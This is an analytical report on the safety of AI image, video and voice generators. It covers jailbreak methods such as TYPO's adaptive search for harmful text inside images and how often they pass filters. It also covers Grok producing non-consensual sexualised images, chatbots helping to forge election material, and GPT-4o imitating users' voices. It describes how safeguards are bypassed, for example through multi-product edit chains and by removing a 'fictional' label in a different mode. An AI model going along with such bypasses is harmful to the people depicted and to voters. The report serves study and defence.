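Other attacks split a forbidden request into parts that look harmless on their own. Chain-of-Jailbreak, one of the earlier methods that Mustafa and colleagues describe, steers a generator towards restricted content over several prompts. ColJailBreak starts with a generated picture and edits in the forbidden elements. Inception spreads the forbidden request across a conversation with a model that remembers earlier messages.

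An input filter fails here if it checks each message alone, because it lacks the accumulated picture or conversation that the generator works from. Giving the filter the same history would remove this disadvantage, but the filter would then have to determine when a series of ordinary edits adds up to a violation. An output filter is better placed to catch the violation because it can examine the combined result, but only if that result is visibly forbidden.

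*TYPO* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Inception on four commercial generators and found success rates of 19% to 34%. The tests were for harmful text inside pictures, whereas earlier attacks on image generators mostly aimed at forbidden objects and scenes, so these rates may understate Inception's success on its original task.

### Harmful text inside a picture

TYPO exploits image generators' improved ability to write text in images. Xie and colleagues first took 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set for language models, and asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to answer each one once as text and once as an image containing text. The model complied with the image requests more often, by an average of 43.8 percentage points. Its training to refuse harmful writing had not fully carried over to text in images.

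Direct requests still failed most of the time. None succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and between 9% and 34% succeeded on the three other commercial models. The researchers therefore built a program that varies the explanation for the request and the appearance of the text. A language model writes the prompt, a second model scores the resulting picture from 0 to 5 for severity and practical usefulness, and the program uses the score to choose its next attempt. A score of 4 or more counts as success.

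TYPO succeeded on 91% to 97% of requests across GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, with an average of only about 2.4 queries to the image model per request. The search helped, but without it the attack still succeeded on 62% of the AdvBench requests to GPT-Image-2. Prompts developed on one model also worked on another 57% to 83% of the time, so models from different companies shared the weakness.

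Xie and colleagues then tried several publicly known filters on the successful attacks against GPT-Image-2:

| Check | Attacks that got past it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter on the prompt | 95% | The prompt avoids explicit terms |
| Filter for unnatural wording | 96% | The prompt reads like ordinary language |
| CLIP image filter | 95% | It matches a picture to broad concepts |
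| Q16 image filter | 78% | It recognises offensive scenes better than written instructions |
| Text recognition followed by a text classifier | 9% for ordinary layouts, up to 81% for unusual ones | Unusual layouts defeat the text recognition |

The last row shows a partial remedy. Software that extracted the words and passed them to a text classifier caught 91% of the attacks with an ordinary layout, but it failed on layouts that people could read and the software couldn't. The Q16 filter caught more attacks than the other image filter, but it also flagged 7% of harmless images.

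Harmful text in images can also get past a filter that interprets prompts well, because the user can give only a general topic and leave the generator to fill in the details. The harmful instructions first appear in the finished image, so an input filter has to predict which details the generator can supply and how many it will include.

### What filters that reason about intent can fix

One reply is that most successful attacks exploit crude filters, and that a model able to reason about a request would recognize these attacks. OpenAI's safety reasoning model applies this idea. OpenAI describes a similar monitor for its video generator Sora 2 as a way to block forbidden videos when someone has got around the input checks.

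Such a model should deal well with misspellings, synonyms and flimsy excuses, because it doesn't depend on particular words. If it can read text in images, it can also apply rules about text to an infographic. Checking the output is especially valuable, because a monitor that recognizes a forbidden scene in a picture can catch it even if the prompt used a negation, a rare language or a substitute for a forbidden term.

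OpenAI measured its low leak rates with fixed sets of prompts, but an attacker who adapts can get very different results. TYPO succeeded on 95% to 97% of requests to GPT-Image-2, which appears to be the developers' version of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Images 2.0 already had the safety reasoning model, so this is strong evidence that adding the model was not enough to close the gap between the filter and the generator. OpenAI's figures may still be accurate, because TYPO searched for weak points and concentrated on harmful writing. TYPO's results may not apply to Images 2.5, whose monitor also considers prompt intent and was described by OpenAI two months after the TYPO study.

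Better reasoning also can't supply missing information about a user's motive. An art student and someone looking for sexual images may send the same prompt, and a safety trainer may ask for the same diagram as a criminal. If the monitor blocks both users, it causes an over-refusal, but allowing both may cause a leak. Providers can reduce this problem by writing more precise rules about which pictures are acceptable whatever the motive. This is fairly easy for a nude sculpture but much harder for a diagram that is useful for both preventing and committing a crime.

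The monitor is also a model that makes its own mistakes, and an attacker can search for them as TYPO did. Before release, providers could run the same kind of search on the complete product and continue after the first success to find out how many different weaknesses it has. A fixed set of hostile prompts can show whether known gaps have closed, but an adaptive search is more likely to find new ones.

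## Harms that the image alone does not show: consent, identity and political deception

Some bans would be hard to enforce even if filters interpreted every prompt and picture correctly. A photograph of a woman in a bikini may be her own holiday picture or a fake that a colleague made from her staff portrait. A picture of a crowded polling station may illustrate a news story or serve as false evidence of fraud. Whether these pictures break a rule depends on the consent of the person shown or on what people will use the picture to claim, which the image alone does not show.

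### Swimwear edits and missing consent

In December 2025, WIRED reported that people on Reddit were trading advice on getting Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into realistic pictures of them in bikinis. The magazine ran a few tests and found that requests in plain English worked on both products. Google replied that its policies forbid sexually explicit content, but a bikini picture usually isn't explicit. OpenAI said it had relaxed some rules that year on adult bodies in non-sexual settings, but still prohibited changing another person's likeness without consent. Within weeks, Grok users were making such edits on a mass scale.

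A better image classifier would not solve the problem of consent. Suppose 1,000 people ask a generator to put the person in a photograph into swimwear. Of these, 700 have that person's permission, often because the photograph is of themselves, and 300 don't. If the pictures in the two groups look alike, the classifier will give them similar scores. A threshold that blocks a tenth of the requests will stop about 30 abusive ones and 70 legitimate ones, and a threshold that blocks nine tenths will stop about 270 and 630. Wherever the provider sets the threshold, only about 30% of the blocked requests will be abusive.

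Real filters can do somewhat better because they sometimes have other clues, such as a user's mention of an ex-partner or a photograph that looks as if a stranger took it from a distance. But someone who wants an abusive picture has no reason to supply such clues.

### Other evidence a system could use

A provider could use face recognition to compare each uploaded or generated face with a list of people who have refused permission. This suits celebrities, whose faces are easy to collect, but it doesn't protect a private person who has never heard of the list. The provider would also have to analyse every face in the uploads, including those of bystanders who don't use the product.

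Errors grow with the length of the list. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, and the errors are independent, the chance that a face wrongly matches at least one of *N* people is:

P(false match) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With an error rate of one in a million and 10,000 people on the list, about 1% of unlisted faces would match someone. With a million people on the list, 63% would. The provider could require a closer match, but the system would then miss more of the people it is supposed to protect. Even a correct match doesn't show whether the person in the picture agreed to this particular edit.

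The provider could instead compare the upload with the output. A bikini picture alone reveals little, but a change from a work suit to a bikini shows that the generator has exposed someone's body. This check doesn't need to identify anyone, and the provider already has both images. If a user makes several edits in a row, the provider has to keep the original photograph for comparison, because each edit may remove only a little clothing. The check would also flag swimwear shops and people trying on swimsuits virtually, and it can't help when the user starts from a written description rather than a photograph.

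An image does not show whether the person in it consented, so a provider can ask the user for proof. A tick box takes almost no effort, but anyone willing to make an abusive picture will also tick a box. A live selfie that matches the upload is stronger evidence, but it only works easily when users edit pictures of themselves. A photograph of five friends would need five checks. The provider would also have to collect biometric data, and it would sometimes reject genuine users whose appearance had changed. Voice-cloning services face a similar choice.

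Finally, a provider can refuse a whole class of edits, as OpenAI did with edits to uploaded photographs of children when it launched GPT-4o's image generator. This requires no identity check and leaves little room for argument about motives. In the swimwear example, if the system recognised every swimwear request, refusing them all would prevent the 300 abusive edits but also block the 700 legitimate ones.

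These measures work better together. A provider could compare every edit with its upload and ask for a selfie only when the edit exposes more of a real person's body. Most users would never have to prove their identity, and people could still make such edits to pictures of themselves. The shop would need some other way to show that its models had agreed.

### Sora 2's permission scheme

OpenAI built a version of this idea into Sora 2, the video generator it released in September 2025. Users could opt in to appearing in videos by creating a "cameo" of themselves, and they had some control over how others used it. OpenAI blocked videos of other real people. At launch, it also refused written requests for public figures, all video uploads, and uploads of images showing a photorealistic person.

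Sora's cameo scheme recorded a person's consent in their account, so the system didn't have to guess from a face whether they had agreed to appear. Because that consent didn't cover every possible video, OpenAI added classifiers for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud involving real people. In a test with hostile prompts, the output checks blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used someone's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable content. For forbidden political persuasion, the figures were 95.5% and 1.3%. The test didn't measure how often Sora showed people without their permission, which the cameo scheme was mainly meant to prevent.

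The restriction held in a simple outside test. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that when the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tried to make videos of well-known people, it succeeded only when it tagged a person's cameo. But Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, used more sophisticated methods and got around the protections within a day of the app's release.

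The scheme also had gaps that a better identity check wouldn't have closed. Dead people can't opt in, and in October 2025 OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. A permission scheme also doesn't cover an invented event with no recognisable person in it, such as a riot at a polling station. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content because it depends heavily on context. The company relied partly on provenance signals, including a visible moving watermark on downloaded videos and an attached record of their origin. These signals may help viewers identify a fake, but they don't prevent anyone from making one.

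In March 2026, OpenAI announced it was closing the Sora app, about six months after launch. The permission scheme therefore had only a short trial, and the closure is not evidence that the scheme failed.

### Fifteen public figures at a protest

In October 2025, the Tow Center compared Sora with products that had looser rules by asking six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. Grok allowed all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Gemini had been one of the most restrictive products until a new release that month, after which it made realistic pictures of people such as Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Swift.

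At the time, OpenAI let people appear in Sora's videos only if they opted in, but public figures who didn't want to appear in ChatGPT's pictures had to fill in a form to opt out. When CJR asked about the difference, the company pointed to the special risks of highly realistic video and audio. The distinction is reasonable, though a convincing still picture can also pass as a news photograph.

Because several of the companies had chosen to allow such pictures, the results mostly measure how strict each company's rules were. They also show a limit of protecting people by banning their names from prompts. When asked to draw the mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani, Grok and Meta AI both produced someone who didn't look like him. A generator that can't draw a newer politician from a name alone may still do it easily from an uploaded photograph, which a ban on names would not catch.

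### False evidence of election fraud

Election fakes often don't need to show a famous person. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI products between February and August 2026 with common falsehoods about American elections. In the written part of the study, all six chatbots rejected the false claims, even under pressure. But every tool the researchers asked for fake images, video or audio produced convincing material, as Ahmed, one of the researchers, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). The fakes included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

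To show that someone could produce fake evidence on a large scale, the researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for it. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, describes this test in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Most of the chatbots had helped plan how to make the material convincing but declined to write the prompts. Grok wrote all 100, with a note that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities. The image tools sometimes added persuasive details that nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials.

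The written and visual results probably differ because the systems had different things to judge. A chatbot can check the claim "Election workers stuffed the ballot boxes" against the information it has, but a picture of someone with a handful of ballots contains no definite claim until somebody adds a caption. The fake memo is easier to check because the image contains both the false claim and the official letterhead. A filter that can read text should therefore have a better chance of stopping forged documents than invented scenes.

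In October 2026, the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators. Only one company had made real safety improvements, according to Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*. Two others had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little, as EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) summarises. The main differences were:

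| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud |
| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Changed little |

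Gemini's missing watermark is a different kind of failure from Meta AI's fake order, because a watermark can affect whether a viewer mistakes the picture for a photograph but not what the generator will draw.

A partial refusal can be easy to undo. In the spring, ChatGPT's slower thinking mode declined to forge a memo from the Department of Homeland Security but offered a version marked as fictional, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". The researchers accepted, then took the result to ChatGPT's faster mode, which removed the mark and inserted the real department's name. OpenAI had closed this gap by October, when the fast mode drew a cartoon of the memo and the slow mode refused.

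In the other case, Runway, a video and image generator, responded to a request for a picture of ballot tampering by drawing the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers uploaded that picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots. Runway's substitution was a sensible safe completion given what Runway knew, and it could not control what another company's product did next. Gemini received an innocent picture and a request for a small edit, but that edit supplied the whole accusation of ballot tampering. A check that compared the upload with the output and considered what the change implied might have caught it.

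### Cartoons in place of photographs

ChatGPT's cartoons result from a policy OpenAI announced two weeks before the midterm elections. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), requests for pictures that depict election interference or might discourage voting now produce stylised illustrations instead of realistic images. The company hopes to allow social commentary while making people less likely to mistake an invented scene for evidence.

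This avoids the need to work out whether a user is a satirist or a fraudster, because a satirist can still use a cartoon of ballot theft but it is nearly useless as proof. It works less well for users with a legitimate need for realism, such as a film-maker planning a scene. It also does little about false information in text. A cartoon poster with the wrong election date could mislead voters as easily as a realistic one, so OpenAI's ban on discouraging voting still has to apply to cartoons.

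The measure was not reliable in its first week. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, describes asking ChatGPT for a scene of ballot destruction and receiving a cartoon. When Pearl asked for a photorealistic version, ChatGPT complied. A CNET reporter had tried a similar follow-up with a different scene, and ChatGPT refused. Gemini refused Pearl's original request, although the Brennan Center had found that its safeguards were getting worse. A single request to each product can reveal a gap but is not enough to rank the products.

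The policy also covers only interference with voting, although a fake can damage a candidate in other ways. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. NewsGuard's *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) found that Google's Nano Banana Pro produced images for all 30 false claims tested, which concerned politicians, public health and brands.

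OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5 found a political leak rate of only 0.35%. Different prompts may explain some of the gap between this and NewsGuard's results, but the definition of failure probably matters more. OpenAI looked for pictures that broke its policies, while NewsGuard looked for pictures that supported a false claim. A realistic picture of a candidate at an event that never happened could count as safe in OpenAI's test and as a failure in NewsGuard's. A low political leak rate in a company's own tests is therefore weak evidence that its generator is hard to use for political deception.

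### Satire, news and the moving line

Providers have changed how much of this they allow. Strict rules did not always prevent disinformation even in 2024, when, according to PolitiFact, OpenAI still blocked images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tried 40 prompts about that year's presidential election on four generators, including ChatGPT Plus and Midjourney, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. OpenAI and Google both loosened their rules in 2025. OpenAI's cartoon policy then tightened the rules for one subject but did not restore the ban on faces.

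Supporters of looser rules can point to the long tradition of mocking politicians, and to politicians' own use of AI video. In 2025, Andrew Cuomo released a campaign advertisement with AI-generated scenes of him driving a subway train. Trump posted an AI video ridiculing Democratic leaders, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with videos of a cartoonish Vance. Newsom had signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes a year earlier. A ban on political likenesses would stop voters from making the kind of satire their leaders were publishing. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, argued that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

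There is also little evidence that these fakes have changed an election. CJR notes that deepfakes did not play a large role in 2024, and the Brennan Center's tests measured what the generators would make, not how many voters saw or believed the output. When a strict product refuses a request, the user can often go to a more permissive one.

One argument for stricter rules is that people can later share satire as fact. Fortune (2024) describes an AI image of Trump with Black voters that was made as a joke but later shared by Trump's supporters as evidence of his popularity. The generator's provider could not have prevented this by correctly judging the original user's motive. Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the Tow Center who used to work in content moderation, warns that politicians' use of AI video normalizes the practice and so helps malicious users. Determined people can switch products,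 but a generator that refuses or returns a cartoon still stops those who would make a fake only if it took one request.

Providers also try to distinguish between users, which they can't do from the image alone. OpenAI forbids large-scale campaign messaging for or against a candidate, but lets campaigns use its products for internal work such as planning and translation. According to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), 39 congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions. Subscribing is allowed, and a flattering portrait of a candidate looks the same whether a fan or a campaign office requested it. To enforce its ban on large-scale messaging, OpenAI has to look for patterns across an account's activity, which means monitoring more of what its users do.

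The arguments for openness are much weaker for the bikini edits. The woman in an uploaded photograph is usually a private person, satire rarely requires undressing her, and labelling the picture as fake doesn't undo the humiliation. Refusing these edits unless users prove that the photograph shows them would block little of value. For public figures and elections, a blanket ban would block more of value, and a clear sign that the picture is invented removes more of the harm. Limits on realism are therefore a better fit, provided that users can't get around them with a follow-up request.

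## Grok: restrictions that held in one product and not in another

In January 2026, the social network X stopped its chatbot, Grok, from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. Sexualised pictures became much rarer in Grok's public replies, but testers still got them when they used Grok in other ways.

Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok. Musk's SpaceX now owns both xAI and X, and has renamed xAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence. On X, users could tag the @grok account in a post and receive a picture as a public reply, or use X's own editing tools, which used Grok. On the Grok.com website or in an app, people could privately chat with Grok or use Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. A filter on the public replies checks only the pictures requested that way.

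### From an app to public replies

xAI launched Grok Imagine in August 2025 with a "spicy" setting that could produce sexual clips of celebrities without their consent, according to Ticong's *From Taylor to Scarlett* (2025). Fifteen groups asked American authorities to investigate that month. But the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) notes that Imagine was then part of a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs.

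In December, the company gave all users image generation and editing, according to Virginia's later lawsuit, as reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). This made the same kind of tool easier to misuse, since people on X could now ask Grok to undress a stranger and have the result posted publicly.

To study the surge that followed, AI Forensics collected 20,000 pictures and 50,000 user requests from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the pictures, and 81% of those people presented as women. Only 6% of all the pictures showed public figures, so blocking famous names would not have prevented most of them. The group used Google's Gemini to judge ages, so its count of apparent minors is approximate.

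The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 of children, as Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI Allow Grok to Enable Digital Sexual* reports. That is about 11,400 an hour. Another analysis, cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, found up to 6,700 an hour during one 24-hour period. A New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak, according to the same article. The estimates for Grok cover different periods and use different definitions, but all are very large.

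### The January restrictions

X's first response was a paywall, which did not prohibit any kind of image. By 9 January, @grok no longer made pictures in its replies for free. But The Verge's *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem* (2026) found that any X user could still open Grok's editing tools and make sexualised images. Paying users could continue as before, and the web version still produced explicit material for free, according to Futurism.

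On 14 January, X announced restrictions on the content itself. It blocked users everywhere from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, but blocked generating such pictures from a written description only where they were illegal. The standalone Imagine app still produced explicit images, as PBS reported that week.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the group's measurement of @grok's pictures on 13 and 14 January and found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. This is good evidence that the public replies had changed, but the measurement began the day before X announced its new rules, so most of the fall probably came before them. The paywall may have driven away many of the people making such requests, or X may have added filters before announcing the rules.

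### What testers found on the other routes

The same AI Forensics update reports that the website and app could make pictures showing full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than what Grok produced on X. On 19 January the group was still finding Imagine output that appeared to show minors, and it alerted French regulators.

Researchers can't sample these routes in the same way. Grok's pictures on X were public by default, but those from the website and app stayed private unless the user shared a link. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* draws on about 1,200 such links, including some indexed by Google or posted on a deepfake pornography forum. Links from such a forum are likely to lead to explicit material, so they show what Imagine could make but not what share of its output was sexual.

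*Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes a Reuters test in which nine reporters, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 tests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.

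On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 tests, or 67%. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the fall is weak evidence of an improvement.

These requests should have been easy to refuse, because the reporters stated outright that the person had not consented. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical requests from Reuters. But only weeks earlier, WIRED had made bikini edits with ChatGPT and Gemini, which showed that those products had not solved the problem of consent.

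Grok was also inconsistent when it didn't comply. Of the 24 tests that produced no sexualised picture, only seven ended with a message calling the request inappropriate. In the others, Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew somebody else. Drawing somebody else could be a deliberate safeguard or a failed edit, so counting refusals would not measure how well the filters worked.

Protection may also have varied with the sex of the person in the photograph. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a safeguard narrower than X's rule, which banned revealing edits of real people, not just women. Six of Reuters' nine reporters were men, and Reuters gave no separate rates by sex, so its overall rates might overstate how often Grok would have complied with requests to edit photos of women.

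In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Imagine links on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. The people shown included celebrities and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the material disappeared after WIRED contacted xAI. A working link shows that xAI had not removed an image, but the image could have been made before any improvement to the filters. Other evidence suggested that the filters still had gaps. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that users were replacing direct requests with veiled descriptions and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly.

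### What a restriction on one route can achieve

The value of restricting one route depends on how many people switch to another. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a forbidden edit in a public reply, and the filter blocks 900 of them. Suppose also that a second route blocks only 20% of such requests, close to the 18% of Reuters' first tests that yielded no sexualised picture. The number of people who get the picture is then:

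Leaks = 100 + 900 × (share who switch) × 0.8

If none of the blocked users switch, there are 100 leaks. If a quarter of them switch there are 280, and if all of them do there are 820. The public measurements don't show what share actually switched. Many people who joined the trend on X may have lost interest when it took more effort, but someone determined to humiliate a former partner would probably try the website.

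Moving the activity out of public view has some value even if everyone switches. A private picture doesn't automatically appear beneath the victim's post, where friends and strangers can see it. But the user can still share it elsewhere, and outside researchers lose the public record they used to measure the problem.

### Failed filters and permissive choices

xAI chose to allow some of Grok's sexual output. Musk had said that Grok could allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, and the spicy setting advertised sexual content, so an explicit video of invented adults may have been within the rules. xAI says it forbids sexual images of children and explicit images of real people without their consent, so those outputs were failures of its restrictions.

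The Reuters results are harder to classify because the reporters did not request full nudity or sex acts, and X's announcement dealt with pictures on X. If the company had chosen to allow bikini edits in the separate chatbot, the 45 pictures resulted from a permissive rule, and the remedy is to extend the ban to the chatbot. If it meant to forbid them everywhere, its filters failed in most of the tests and need better detection. X and the website may also have used different models, since press accounts call the generator behind the pictures on X "Aurora" and the one on the website "Imagine".

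xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked for comment. Its public position is that the users were to blame. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a user it accused of making child sexual abuse material, and described Grok in the complaint as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". According to one of its court filings, xAI had helped get at least 244 users arrested.

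In a November statement quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that it had acted promptly and that its protections should block any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

Circumvention explains some of what WIRED found in June, but not the Reuters results, because the Reuters reporters used no disguised wording and even gave Grok reasons to refuse. The number of arrests may also overstate how useful the company's reports to the authorities are. Harrison Dupré notes that more than 90% of xAI's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States, were unusable because they lacked key information.

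Understaffing may partly explain the inconsistency. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to keep the rules consistent across a social network, a website and an app.

### Uneven protection in other products

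OpenAI lets developers who use its GPT-Image models leave moderation at the default level or set it to "low", which filters less strictly. Two apps built on the same generator can therefore allow different pictures, and testing one doesn't reliably show what the other allows. The setting may not be the only influence, because the developer mentioned earlier reported rejections even on "low".

Restrictions can also differ within a single app. Forging the Homeland Security memo described earlier required using both of ChatGPT's modes, so testing each mode separately with the original request could have missed the problem.

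A provider can reasonably restrict some products less than others. A publisher of medical textbooks needs pictures that a children's drawing app should block, and a developer may have other checks in place. Looser restrictions are a weakness when the provider intends a ban to apply everywhere but enforces it only in its best-known product.

### Investigations in Britain and the European Union

British law had a gap much like the one in Grok's restrictions. Ofcom (2026), the country's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could investigate X because the Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other. It could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service created illegal images, because the Act generally doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. The Act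 does cover pornography made this way, but only requires the service to keep children out with age checks. From 6 February, a separate law made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, whichever product a person uses.

Ofcom also announced that its researchers would use their own accounts to test X, and Grok on X, in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that the case was still open in mid-October and that Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had dropped the part about protecting children from pornography, without reaching a finding, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. It planned another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company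 up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI in February. In July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). An order against xAI could apply to the generator itself, which Ofcom's case against X does not cover.

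Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission's spokesman called the pictures illegal and "appalling" in early January. The Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January, and it was still pending at the start of December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave an integrated chatbot out of its safety assessment by treating it as a separate product.

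An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools also took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. But the ban is part of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems themselves, so it could apply to a standalone app that a law on platforms would miss.

Canada's privacy commissioner preliminarily concluded that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate safeguards from the start. InternetUA reported in June that the commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

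### Lawsuits and legislation in the United States

Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, they acknowledged that the company's latest measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualised images, but asked how it would make those measures effective and remove existing images. They also wanted X users to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content. This would protect people's posts on X, but not a photograph that someone had saved and uploaded to the website. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent.

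Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law, alleging that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday use (Insurance Journal, 2026). Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia brought separate but coordinated cases against SpaceX, X and the former xAI.

The two states' cases depend partly on whether Grok's filters failed or the companies chose to be permissive. Virginia alleges that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", which the companies used to attract users. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the states also accuse the companies of misleading the public by claiming to have strong protections. The states say Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and even advises users on getting around its limits. They want courts to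 end these practices, impose financial penalties and order the return of illegal profits. These allegations come from newly filed cases that no court has decided yet. SpaceX had told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, including some about Grok.

Congress has dealt mainly with what happens after someone makes an image. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, when the person shown asks. This should help a victim who finds a public link, but not one who doesn't know the image exists. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The Senate has passed it, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026).

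## Conversational voice models and the limit to approved voices

Voice assistants raise two problems that Grok's pictures did not. The user hears each word moments after the model produces it, and the model can speak in voices that nobody chose for it, including the user's own. Providers therefore limit the model to a few recorded voices and check that it uses only those while it speaks.

### Why the model can continue in any voice

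The original voice feature in ChatGPT chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the result as slow and stilted, and notes that information could be lost between the models. The lost information included the sound of the user's voice, which incidentally made the feature safer, because the third model received only text and could not copy that voice.

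GPT-4o instead uses a single network that works directly with sound. People almost always finish a sentence in the voice they started it in, so a model that learns to continue speech also learns to keep the same voice, whoever it belongs to.

Removing ChatGPT's ability to continue a voice would spoil the product, because ChatGPT needs that ability to have a consistent voice of its own. In training, OpenAI put a sample of an approved voice in the system message, the instructions that come before a conversation, and rewarded replies in that voice. But once the user starts talking, the conversation contains a second voice that the model could continue instead.

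### The voice that changed in 2024

In one of the rare cases in which GPT-4o imitated a user without being asked, it burst out with "No!" in a tester's voice. Coughs and background noise were behind some of these cases. OpenAI also pointed out that spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and that more of those turns are cut off or garbled.

OpenAI did not say how a garbled message leads to imitation. A plausible explanation is that the model treats the user's turn as unfinished, so the most likely continuation is more speech in the user's voice.

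OpenAI responded with two guardrails. First, it trained the model on approved voices that it had recorded with actors. This makes the model more likely to continue in the right voice but doesn't remove its ability to imitate other voices, and OpenAI acknowledged that accidental imitation remained a weakness. Second, it added a separate classifier that compares the speech with the chosen voice as the model generates it. If the two don't match, the system ends the conversation.

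### What 100% recall does and does not show

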